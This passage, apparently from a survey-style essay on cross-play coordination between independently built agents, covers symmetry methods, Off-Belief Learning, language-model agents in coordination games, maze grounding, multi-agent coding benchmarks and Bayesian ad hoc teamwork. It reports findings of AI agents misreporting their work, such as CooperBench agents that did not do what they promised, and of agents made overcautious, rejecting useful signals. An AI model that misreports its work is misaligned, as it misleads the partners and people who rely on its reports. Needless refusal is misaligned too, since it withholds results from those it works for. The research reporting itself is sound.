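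Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, replace the list with relabellings that agents learn from play. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal self-play policy, provided the policies keep some randomness in their choices. Every ordinary symmetry meets this condition, and so do some other relabellings. Suppose two players can earn a point immediately by both choosing 0, or one step later by both choosing 1. Swapping the two actions changes the course of the game, so it is not an ordinary symmetry, but it preserves the total reward. A player from a pair that has settled on 0 will still clash with a player from a pair that has settled on 1.

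To find these relabellings, a developer trains several self-play policies. The developer then picks two actions to swap and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the altered policies still score well. The relabellings that best preserve the score go into the Other-Play objective. Developers do this independently, so they need to agree on the procedure but not on its results.

In Hanabi, agents that used 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64 points in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that used all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for agents trained by ordinary self-play. This supports the idea that many clashing conventions are unrelated to colour.

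The results in OvercookedV2 are less impressive. On the one kitchen layout that Muglich and colleagues tested, the learned relabellings raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents became much worse with their own partners. The method also doesn't help in the two-round game with two levers, since no one-to-one relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

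### Symmetry through randomness

Training with a high entropy coefficient, which sets the reward for randomness, can produce symmetric policies without a list of the task's symmetries. Forkel and colleagues proved that if the coefficient is large enough, training leads to the same policy from any starting point.

This policy must be symmetric. Training settles where the pull towards higher scores balances the pull towards randomness. A symmetry does not change the game, so if the pulls balance at one policy, they also balance at its relabelled version. Above a certain level of randomness, they balance at only one policy, so the policy and its relabelled version must be the same.

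A policy trained this way may be too random to play well, so after training the developer makes it always choose its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, this method scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues' own version of Off-Belief Learning scored 24.30 in cross-play. The result casts doubt on the need for learned relabellings in Hanabi, since Muglich and colleagues used them with the same basic training algorithm and reached only 21.64.

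Developers may not have to agree on an exact level of randomness. Hanabi agents trained at different levels cooperated almost perfectly if both levels were high and fairly close. But agents that remembered only their latest observation needed much higher levels than agents with a longer memory, so the right setting depends on how the agent is built.

The proof applies to an idealised form of training, with a separate table entry for every history and no noise. Forkel and colleagues originally extended it to noisy training, but found a mistake in the extension and now present that part as a conjecture.

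The method also fails in games where a good plan needs a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues tested a version of Cat and Dog in which Bob gets 1 point for declining to guess. The agents learned to remove the wall when the penalty for doing so was 3 points. With a penalty of 8, removing the wall was still the best symmetric plan, with a total of 2 points against 1 for ending the game, but Alice ended the game. Removing the wall was better for her only if Bob, once he saw the animal, earned more than 9 of the possible 10 points on average, and a Bob trained to behave randomly was not reliable enough to do that.

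The lever game has a similar difficulty. If a partner is almost equally likely to pull any lever, a lever that pays 1.0 looks better than the one that pays 0.9, so the agents favor the nine levers that pay 1.0, on which they cannot coordinate. Forkel and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two options pay 3 and one pays 2, provided both agents choose the same option. High-entropy agents choose at random between the two options that pay 3, so they match half the time and average 1.5. They would get 2 if both chose the third option.

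### Conventions formed during play

Off-Belief Learning prevents agents from inventing codes before they meet, but it also stops them from developing useful ones together. Muglich and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players try to pull the same one of three levers. The players choose at random in the first round and match a third of the time. If they match, both can repeat their choice, and if not, both can switch to the lever that neither has pulled. Other-Play finds this plan, which always succeeds in the second round and averages 4/3 points in total if a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. The third lever makes the game easier than the two-lever version because it leaves only one natural way to continue after either result.

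Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning choose at random in both rounds and average 2/3. The method works only in games where players take turns, so the developer must split each simultaneous choice into two moves, with the first hidden from the second player. The second player treats the hidden move as random and has no reason to prefer any lever. The first player expects this and has no preference either.

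In the original lever game, the same reasoning leads both players to choose the wrong levers. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it calculates an expected reward of 0.1 for each 1.0 lever and 0.09 for the 0.9 lever. It picks one of the nine 1.0 levers at random, and the first player does the same. They average 0.11, whereas they would have scored 0.9 with Other-Play.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to one another and establish conventions within a game, and that Off-Belief Learning does not capture this. Its higher levels allow more inferences from a partner's behaviour, but training fixes these inferences in advance, so they do not adjust to what a particular partner has been doing.

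### When developers describe the game differently

All these methods assume that the developers train their agents on the same game. For Other-Play, both descriptions of the game must have the same symmetries. A small change to the lever game shows what happens when they do not.

Suppose one of the nine better levers pays 1.01. Alice's instruments show payoffs to one decimal place, so she sees nine levers at 1.0 and one at 0.9. Bob's show two decimal places, so he sees one lever at 1.01, eight at 1.00 and one at 0.90. Both developers use Other-Play correctly. Alice finds nine interchangeable levers and pulls the 0.9 lever. Bob finds only eight, and since the 1.01 lever is unique, he pulls that. They score nothing every time because they pull different levers.

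| | Bob sees one decimal place | Bob sees two decimal places |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice sees one decimal place** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Alice sees two decimal places** | 0 | 1.01 |

Bob's more precise instruments lower the pair's score by 0.9 points. Neither developer would discover the problem by pairing separately trained copies of their own agent, because those copies would score perfectly in the game as that developer describes it. The implementations of Other-Play that Wolski and colleagues compared could not have exposed it either, because they all used the same description of Yōkai.

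The label-free coordination game rules this problem out by definition. Each developer's version is an exact relabelling of the same game, so every symmetry in one version has a counterpart in the other. Alice's game has two levels of payoff and Bob's has three, so no relabelling can match them.

Off-Belief Learning needs both agents' descriptions to include the facts the agents rely on, though their symmetries need not match. If Alice's model of Cat and Dog leaves out that Bob can see the animal once the wall is gone, she has no reason to pay to remove the wall.

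In the lever game, Bob's developer could try to solve the problem by treating payoffs within 0.05 of each other as equal. Bob would then see nine interchangeable levers, as Alice does, and pull the 0.9 lever. But with a tolerance of 0.2, all ten levers would look the same, and he would choose at random. The developers therefore have to agree at least roughly on which differences matter.

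## How language-model agents from different developers miscoordinate

Agents built on language models have all learned from human writing and can read the rules of a game in English. Their developers might therefore avoid settling these details in advance by having each agent do what a reader of English would find obvious. This works only if separately developed models pick out the same action as obvious.

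### Games without conversation

Hayler and colleagues tested language models in nine small games, including Cat and Dog and Narrow Tunnel. The researchers told the agents how cross-play works and instructed them to aim for a high cross-play score. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle fits only one of them, so one has to wait. A video shows two Waymo cars facing a real version of this problem, hesitating at a narrow passage as each tries to let the other through.

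For the tests of code agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote six programs per game. The table shows average scores for five of the games. Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, with a maximum score of 100. Narrow Tunnel deducts a point for every turn. The other three games have a maximum score of 10.

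| Game | Program paired with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

In Cat and Dog, programs written by different models scored worse together than they would have if Alice had ended every game immediately. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with other models' programs.

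Text agents, which reply with one move at a time, had similar trouble. In the round of Cat and Dog in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost 10 points, both models justified their choices as usual or natural. Gemini reasoned that an action usually stands for the first option and inaction for the second, so "on" meant cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so "on" meant dog. A reader of English can understand both arguments, but there is no reason in the language to prefer either one. GPT-5.2 could also have declined to guess, but it never considered this in its reasoning.

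In repeated trials, Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned the light on regardless of which animal Alice saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe plan, which was to remove the wall when playing Alice and decline to guess after a signal when playing Bob.

The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This should have helped any model with a settled idea of the natural code, because its copy would have the same idea. Instead, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and turned the light on for both animals. When Alice saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the wall more than 95% of the time to around 50%. The models acted as if they could rely on a consistent code that they did not have.

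Changing the wording affected models differently. When the signals were a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. Qwen3-14B also ended the game more often, and a German translation strengthened this effect. Agents that read the same website in different languages could therefore choose different actions even if they run on the same model.

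Newer models gave mixed results. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three of them, playing Alice, removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model can write out its thinking before answering.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

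More reasoning helped all three, but GPT-5.6 Sol still removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini. Its average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often made up a shared convention and relied on its partner to follow it.

A single cautious agent can sometimes protect the pair from a low score. In a later round of tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice in 20 games with four different models as Bob and scored 5 every time, which is the score for removing the wall. The 12 pairings of different models, with five games each, averaged 2.9.

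### Where the meanings of words help

In the game Tiny Hanabi, agents can sometimes use labels to settle on a convention. Each player receives card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before replying. Choosing B secures 8 points without a signalling code. In the symmetric version, the players can earn 10 points with either of two codes: A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points because nearly all of them matched the first letter with the lower number. Learning methods that ignore labels cannot use this clue, so they choose B and score 8.

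In the original version of the game, only one code always earns 10, and it is the reverse of the alphabetical one, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. A method that ignores labels finds it easily. But the labels made the alphabetical code a second plausible convention. Some of the programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and the average for different models was 6.48.

Alphabetical order is also an unreliable guide. In Cat and Dog, many programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used "on" for cat. Others treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, so they used "off" for cat. An agent that sorts the animals in German would put *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) and reverse the code.

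Models also differ in how much weight they give to labels. Hayler and colleagues built a game in which agents could coordinate on either a lever that paid slightly more (1.01) or one marked with a big red arrow. Either choice is sensible if the partner makes it too. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro always chose the higher payoff.

Text agents did much better in Hint-Guess, where success depends on ordinary human reasoning. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and indicates it by showing one of their own cards. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the guesser has to realise that the hinter would have shown a different card for any other target. Text agents running on models from four developers performed about as well as people and used the same reasoning. Code agents did poorly because their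 programs fell back on arbitrary rules, such as sorting the cards or counting positions. Whether language provides common ground therefore depends partly on an agent's architecture.

### A shared text of principles

To address miscoordination, Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer add a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles, to its agent's instructions. Their handwritten version, which mentions no particular game, instructs an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such conventions, the agent checks whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one in use and whether two similar players could swap roles.

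With these principles, all 16 pairings of four models in Cat and Dog scored exactly 5, including the four in which a model played with itself. When the models instead received worked examples of good coordination from three other games, pairings of different models averaged about 4.8, but individual pairings ranged from −1 to 7.

The principles also stopped agents from forming useful conventions. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice can reveal the right answer in every round for a safe total of 50, but two agents can do better if they notice what a signal meant in an early round and keep using it that way. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both scored exactly 50. The agents kept rejecting signals as arbitrary, although ten rounds gave them time to establish a meaning. Hayler and colleagues point out that Off-Belief Learning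 would behave the same way.

The paper favors this excessive caution over clashing conventions, but its results suggest that the better choice depends on the partner. In the same game, programs by different models improved from 25.49 to 36.23 with the principles, still below the safe 50. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, the principles lowered the average for different models from 9.53 to 7.10 because they discouraged an alphabetical code that had been working.

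The principles can also leave agents waiting for each other. In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, with a penalty of 1,000 points. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score when playing with a copy of itself rose from about −150 to −16, because the bridge no longer collapsed. But the share of failed games also rose, from 14% to 30%, because each agent often waited for the other to go first.

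Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for better principles by proposing texts and keeping those that raised cross-play scores. The resulting principles are to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations by the partner and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses an unstated reason. The new text is about a third as long as the handwritten version and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, but neither text improved text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

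### Reaching agreement by talking

Agents that can talk can also agree on a convention before they need it. People do this constantly in conversation by checking that they understand a word or reference in the same way, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call grounding.

Davidson and colleagues use maze experiments to test whether language models do this. Each maze is a six-by-six grid, and a solution usually takes seven to nine steps. The two agents can converse freely for up to 50 turns, and both must agree to a move before it counts. A third model reads the transcript and extracts the route. The researchers then check the route under many possible notations, so that the agents are not penalized for using an unusual but consistent one.

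The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the distance still left when the agents stop. If the route is eight steps long and they stop two steps short, they score 0.75. The score is negative if they end up further from the goal than they started.

Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, first with the whole map and then with the two incomplete maps, to separate skill at mazes from skill at working together. About half of the 32 models were nearly perfect with the whole map, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the two incomplete maps. Nearly all the models did worse still when a copy of the same model held the second map. This further drop is the collaboration gap, and it was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

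OpenAI's GPT-5 was an exception. It solved mazes of up to 12 by 12 cells alone, and did almost as well with a copy of itself on 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 mazes. Its few apparent failures on the smaller mazes were scoring errors. The gap is therefore a weakness of particular models rather than an inevitable result of conversation.

The two Grok-3 agents that read coordinates in opposite orders show how the gap can arise. When the first reported an open path at (1,2), the second would look up a cell that its own map marked as a wall. The first agent added to the confusion by reporting that (2,1) was also open, although its map hid that cell. It did not explain its coordinates, which would have taken one sentence and removed the confusion over notation.

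OpenAI's o3 opened by specifying a coordinate system, giving the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing what to do next. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but did not propose a way to name locations. Across a larger sample of conversations, pairs that did more of this grounding also scored higher, even after controlling for model family and route length. A hidden difference in ability could account for some of this correlation.

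The experiment's instructions may have discouraged grounding by telling the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry. Models working alone received the same instruction but had no partner to agree on a notation with.

### Who speaks first

Which agent speaks first can change the result. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a conversation that GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still suggested coordinates but no longer tried to reconstruct the whole map, and instead looked for the next step. GPT-4.1 mini likewise copied o3's conventions when o3 went first.

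This suggests an inexpensive improvement that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference, in which a strong model opens the conversation and a weaker one then replaces it. In their test, o3 exchanged a few messages with a weak model before a second copy of the weak model took over from o3. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message gave them a notation and a starting point, but it could not have given them the solution because o3 had seen only its own half of the map.

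The strong model helped less the later it joined the weak models' conversation. A developer that cannot choose its partner's model may therefore gain most by using its best model for the first message. However, the weak models in the test adopted o3's notation without dispute, and a partner with firm habits of its own might not.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short messages that a copy of itself could follow but that caused trouble for weaker partners. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models, though both kinds of pairs disagreed about much the same things.

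Disagreement was sometimes useful. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move that xAI's Grok-3 mini had proposed. Grok-3 mini went back over the shared map and asked whether Gemini agreed, and Gemini corrected its mistake. Grok-3 mini stayed close to its high score with most partners, which shows that a capable agent can make up for some of an unfamiliar partner's errors.

### Mixed teams that do better

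Results from Hanabi seem more encouraging. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of two to five players in which one player was Grok-3 mini and the rest were OpenAI's o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between all-Grok-3 mini teams, which averaged 14.9 out of 25, and all-o4-mini teams, which averaged 11.3. Agents trained by ordinary self-play, when mixed, usually score far below both partners' levels.

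Pairs of a strong and a weak model often scored between the two models' own levels in the maze too, so the maze results conflict with the Hanabi results less than they seem to. But some pairs, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, scored below both levels. The Hanabi teams did not, and there are several possible reasons why.

In Hanabi, a player can hint only at a colour or a number. Ramesh and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions about how the game numbers cards after a play or discard. Unlike the two Grok-3 agents in the maze, these agents therefore could not use different notations from each other.

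Some failures also don't show up in the scores. Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points when a third mistake ended the game, so a team that misread a hint and lost after 12 successful plays would score 12 instead of the usual 0. In the small version of Hanabi that Hayler and colleagues ran, many failures came from such misreadings. The player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was safe to play, but the player who gave it had not meant that.

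A stronger member's skill can also raise a mixed team's total score even if the team coordinates badly. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) scored coordination separately from ordinary tasks. It compared six mixed teams of three with the average scores of the same models when each was teamed with copies of itself. All six mixed teams earned lower coordination rewards, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but most did better on ordinary tasks. As a result, five of the six had total scores within 0.8 points of the comparison, and the totals alone would not have revealed the loss in coordination.

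Ramesh and colleagues describe their result as preliminary because it rests on one pair of models. It shows that agents unfamiliar with each other can benefit from a stronger teammate when the rules already determine what their messages mean. It leaves open how much better the team would have done with shared conventions.

### Coding agents on one project

Agents from different developers already work on the same software. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. From each project, they took one pair of requests that were open at the same time and tried to merge them. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents.

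Differences in the agents' design are only one possible explanation. Projects that use several agents may differ from the others in other ways, and some developers may give two agents the same task to compare them, which would produce overlapping changes. Pairs from different agents were also rare, making up 0.5% of all overlapping pairs and occurring in only 122 of 2,807 projects.

Changes that merge without a conflict can still be incompatible. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes it faster by keeping copies of prices in memory, and changes the update function so that it deletes outdated copies. Another agent, unaware of the copies, adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't delete the outdated copies. Each change works alone, but together they make the program report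 old prices.

To study such failures, Xia and colleagues took 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework, and used a script to change how each one worked while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The combined program failed in 105 of 108 runs. A message describing the change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. The researchers generated this message from the script, so it was complete and accurate. The result therefore shows how much good communication could help, but not how well agents would communicate on their own.

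These failures may be uncommon in finished software. In 834 runs on real pairs of Django pull requests, Xia and colleagues found only one failure, perhaps because human reviewers had already made the changes compatible. In the constructed tests, the other "agent" was a script, so missing information caused the failures without any difference between two models.

Agents that can write their own messages to each other can still coordinate poorly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of the same model separate features to add to one program and let them chat freely. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as when one agent built both features. Chatting reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents were good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but in one failed task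 they did so without ever discussing which values their code should use.

As in the mazes, the opening message mattered. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a plan and 51.5% of those that did not. Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to agents that acted as if their partner's work did not exist, even though the partner had clearly described it. They attributed another 32% to agents that did not do what they had promised. The partner could not check, because each agent worked on a separate copy of the code.

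Direct tests of models from different developers building one program together are still small. *AgentRoom* (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Codex or Gemini on one coding task, with three scored runs for each pair. On average, code from both mixed pairs passed fewer tests than code from two copies of Sonnet, but a language model acting as judge rated the pair with Codex highest. The paper treats these results as exploratory.

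Assigning roles in advance can remove some of the need to negotiate. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles and enforces them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20 percentage points more tasks in a team than alone, and GPT-5.4 solved 15.6 points more. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained only 2.2 points, and some models did worse.

Which agent takes which role also matters when the agents come from different developers. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had one model write code and another review it, and measured the share of tasks that ended with a correct program.

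| Writer | No reviewer | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained more from Claude's review than from its own, so a reviewer from another developer is not necessarily a disadvantage. Claude's work got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed it, although the margins of error for that comparison overlap. These agents needed far less common ground than two agents working at the same time, because the reviewer could read the finished code instead of predicting what its partner would do.

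## Inferring an unknown partner from its behaviour

An agent that acts at the same time as its partner has to predict the partner's next move, whereas a code reviewer can read what its partner has already produced. If the two agents interact for long enough, one can learn to predict the other from its earlier moves. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how to design such an agent. Mirsky and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this research: the agents cannot agree on roles or train together beforehand, the designer controls only one of them, and all of them aim to succeed at the common task. The agent may still start with general knowledge. In a football match between strangers, for example, it can guess that a fast teammate will make a good striker.

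### Partner types and Bayes' rule

The usual approach is to give the agent a list of partner types. A partner type is a hypothesis about the partner's policy, which the agent uses to predict the partner's actions. The agent then follows five steps:

1. Give each type a starting probability, called its prior. Designers often make the priors equal.
2. Observe the partner's action.
3. Multiply each type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken that action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
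4. Choose the action with the best average result across the types, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If *h* is the history so far and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*) is the chance that type θ takes action *a* after it, then

*P*(θ | *h*, *a*) = *P*(θ | *h*) π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *h*) / Σ<sub>θ′</sub> *P*(θ′ | *h*) π<sub>θ′</sub>(*a* | *h*)

Suppose a partner plays left or right each round, and the pair scores a point whenever the agent picks the same side. The agent's list has two partner types, each with a prior of 0.5. Type A plays left with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.3. If the partner plays left in the first three rounds, the probability of type A rises to 0.729/(0.729 + 0.027), or about 0.96.

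| Lefts in a row | Probability of type A | Predicted chance that the next move is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

This works well if the partner is one of the two types. But suppose it plays left with probability 0.6. Each left multiplies the odds of A against B by 3, and each right divides them by 7. Ten typical moves contain six lefts and four rights, so they multiply the odds by 3<sup>6</sup>/7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.3. After 100 typical moves, the agent considers B about 150,000 times as likely as A.

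The agent is now almost certain, wrongly, that its partner is the type that plays left 30% of the time, so it plays right and matches its partner in 40% of rounds. Before the first move, its equal mixture of the two types predicted left with probability 0.6, which was exactly correct. It would have matched in 60% of rounds by always playing left, so learning made its play worse. Its near-certainty didn't reveal the error, because the probabilities compare the types only with each other. The agent could have found the error by comparing the 30% lefts it predicted with the 60% it saw.

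### Where the types come from

Experts can write types by hand as small programs. Designers can also learn them from data, often as decision trees, which predict a move through a series of simple questions. One project in the survey by Mirsky and colleagues obtained a varied set of behaviours by using many students' submissions for an assignment.

If no such data exist, designers can generate partners by reinforcement learning, which requires only the task itself. They must also make the partners differ in useful ways. Some use genetic algorithms, which alter and recombine policies over many generations. Others change the training objective to encourage variety, or add rewards for particular styles of play.

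Training with a varied population does not guarantee success with partners from outside it. Any-Play's score in Hanabi roughly halved when its partners came only from algorithms that were not designed to cooperate with strangers. Off-Belief Learning, which does not try to identify its partner, was the first method to lead in two-player games with the human proxies.

Many newer methods replace the list with a learned embedding. A neural network called an encoder turns observations of a teammate into a short series of numbers, which the agent's policy takes as input. Partners that behave alike should receive similar numbers, so the agent may be able to place a new partner between two familiar ones, which the agent with types A and B could not do. But the encoder was trained only on the training partners' behaviour, so its numbers may carry little information about a new partner that plays in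 a way none of them did.

### Choosing an action

An agent with explicit types can plan ahead by simulation. In Monte Carlo tree search, it draws a type according to the current probabilities, plays out a possible future in which the partner follows that type, and repeats this many times to find which first move leads to the best results. The agent must be able to run each type as a program, and the search becomes difficult when there are very many possible situations or when they vary continuously, as in robot football.

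PLASTIC-Policy avoids the search by reusing policies that worked with past teams. While the agent plays with each team, it records how situations change from one moment to the next. When it joins an unknown team, it finds the situation in each past team's records that is closest to the present one and compares what happened next with what happens now. Suppose a teammate moves two metres towards the goal. If a player on team X moved 1.8 metres forward in a similar situation and a player on team Y moved two metres back, the new team is more likely to resemble X, so the agent relies more on the policy that worked with X. A later method, AATEAM, trains a neural network for each teammate type to recognise that type from a longer stretch of play instead of a single change.

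Whole-team policies handle complicated environments well, but they are less suitable for a team with a new mixture of members. If one teammate plays like a member of team X and another like a member of team Y, an agent that assigns a type to each player can represent the mixture, while an agent with only a policy for each team cannot. Mirsky and colleagues describe E-HBA, which combines the two approaches.

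An agent may also not need a model of its partner's policy. Some methods start from a list of tasks and calculate how inefficient the partner's behaviour would be for each one. A cook who walks straight to the onions is probably fetching an onion, because the walk would be a detour for someone who wanted a plate. Both agents must divide the work into roughly the same tasks, but the observer does not have to know how the cook chooses between them.

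### Teams that change

In an open team, agents join and leave during the task, so an agent cannot use a policy that assumes a fixed number of teammates. The GPL method infers an embedding for each teammate present and combines these embeddings to choose an action.

*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that joins a team of different robots at any point in a tidying task. The newcomer broadcasts its state and capabilities, such as its height, battery life and the weight it can lift, and its teammates reply with theirs. A language model then proposes several subtasks, ranks them, and checks them one by one against the teammates' messages until it finds a feasible one. Because the newcomer can ask its teammates for information, it has to infer much less than an agent that only observes their behaviour,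 but it relies on them to understand its messages and answer truthfully.

Teammates may also adapt to the agent, which can be an advantage if the agent knows how they adapt. In some methods, the agent assumes that a teammate always chooses its best response to what the agent has been doing, and leads it step by step towards a better way of coordinating. In others, the agent learns from experience how a teammate's strategy changes between interactions.

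Experimenting with an adaptive partner can also be dangerous, because one wrong move may end any chance of cooperation. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) considers a repeated game in which Alice knows the payoffs but Bob could be using any strategy. Her success is measured by her long-run average payoff. Suppose that one possible Bob cooperates forever if Alice's first move is left and never cooperates if it is right, while another possible Bob does the reverse. Alice can only learn which Bob she has met by moving, and she can't undo the effect of a wrong first move. No learning method can therefore guarantee success with both, even though Alice could easily work with either if she knew which one she faced.

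### A grain of truth

The agent with types A and B failed because the partner's true policy was not on its list. Suppose the designer adds a type C, which plays left with probability 0.6, and gives it a prior of only 1%. Ten typical moves raise the odds of C against B almost sevenfold. C becomes as probable as B after about 20 moves and has a probability above 99% after 50.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in infinitely repeated games who update by Bayes' rule and choose their best policy. They proved that these players learn to predict how play will unfold if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The simplest way to meet the condition on beliefs is to give the other players' true strategies some positive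 probability, however small, which researchers call a grain of truth.

A short derivation shows why a small probability is enough. Let μ be the partner's true policy, *w* its prior, and ξ the agent's mixture of all its types. The mixture includes μ with weight *w*, and the other types can only add to the total, so for every history *h*

ξ(*h*) ≥ *w* μ(*h*)

Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total surprise exceeds that of an observer who knows μ by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*) bits. One extra bit corresponds to giving an event half the probability it should have had. A prior of 1% allows about 6.6 extra bits over the whole interaction, and a prior of one in a million allows about 20. The bound holds even if the partner's behaviour changes. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the true hypothesis can describe a partner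 that is itself learning.

Agents that predict each other accurately may still fail to cooperate, because a Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to always defect. In Cat and Dog, if Bob declines to guess after a light signal, removing the wall for 5 points is an equilibrium, although the pair could earn 10 with a shared code.

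Keeping the true policy on the list is also surprisingly hard. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where it works, from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Policy π<sub>*t*</sub> cooperates until round *t*, or until the partner defects, and then defects forever. The list contains these policies and one with no set final round, which defects only after the partner does. An agent that expects its partner to use a policy on this list does best with a policy that is also on it, because once either agent has defected, defection is the only sensible reply. Two such agents therefore have a grain of truth about each other, meaning that each one's list includes the other's true policy. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

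If tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is added to the set of policies an agent considers, the set no longer contains its own best responses. A partner that plays tit for tat will return to cooperation after the agent does, so an agent that suspects it has such a partner may do best to defect and later cooperate again. None of the original policies does that. The agent's best policy is therefore outside the set, and a second agent that considers the same set has no hypothesis that describes the first. Finding a large set of policies that contains its own best responses is called the grain-of-truth problem.

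### Nachbar's result

An agent has to leave some possible policies out of consideration, because no forecasting rule can learn to predict every partner. Nachbar (1996) explains why in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. For any rule, there is a possible partner that plays left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise. The rule's forecast for this partner is wrong by at least one half in every round.

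Nachbar then asked whether the players could choose reasonable lists without already knowing what to expect of each other. He calls a pair of lists neutral if it meets several conditions of even-handedness. For example, the lists must not depend on the payoffs and must treat both players alike. If a policy is on a list, the same policy with its moves renamed must be too, and a list that includes randomised policies must also include some deterministic ones. A list of all policies that remember only the last ten rounds would be neutral, as would a list of all policies that fit in a finite computer program.

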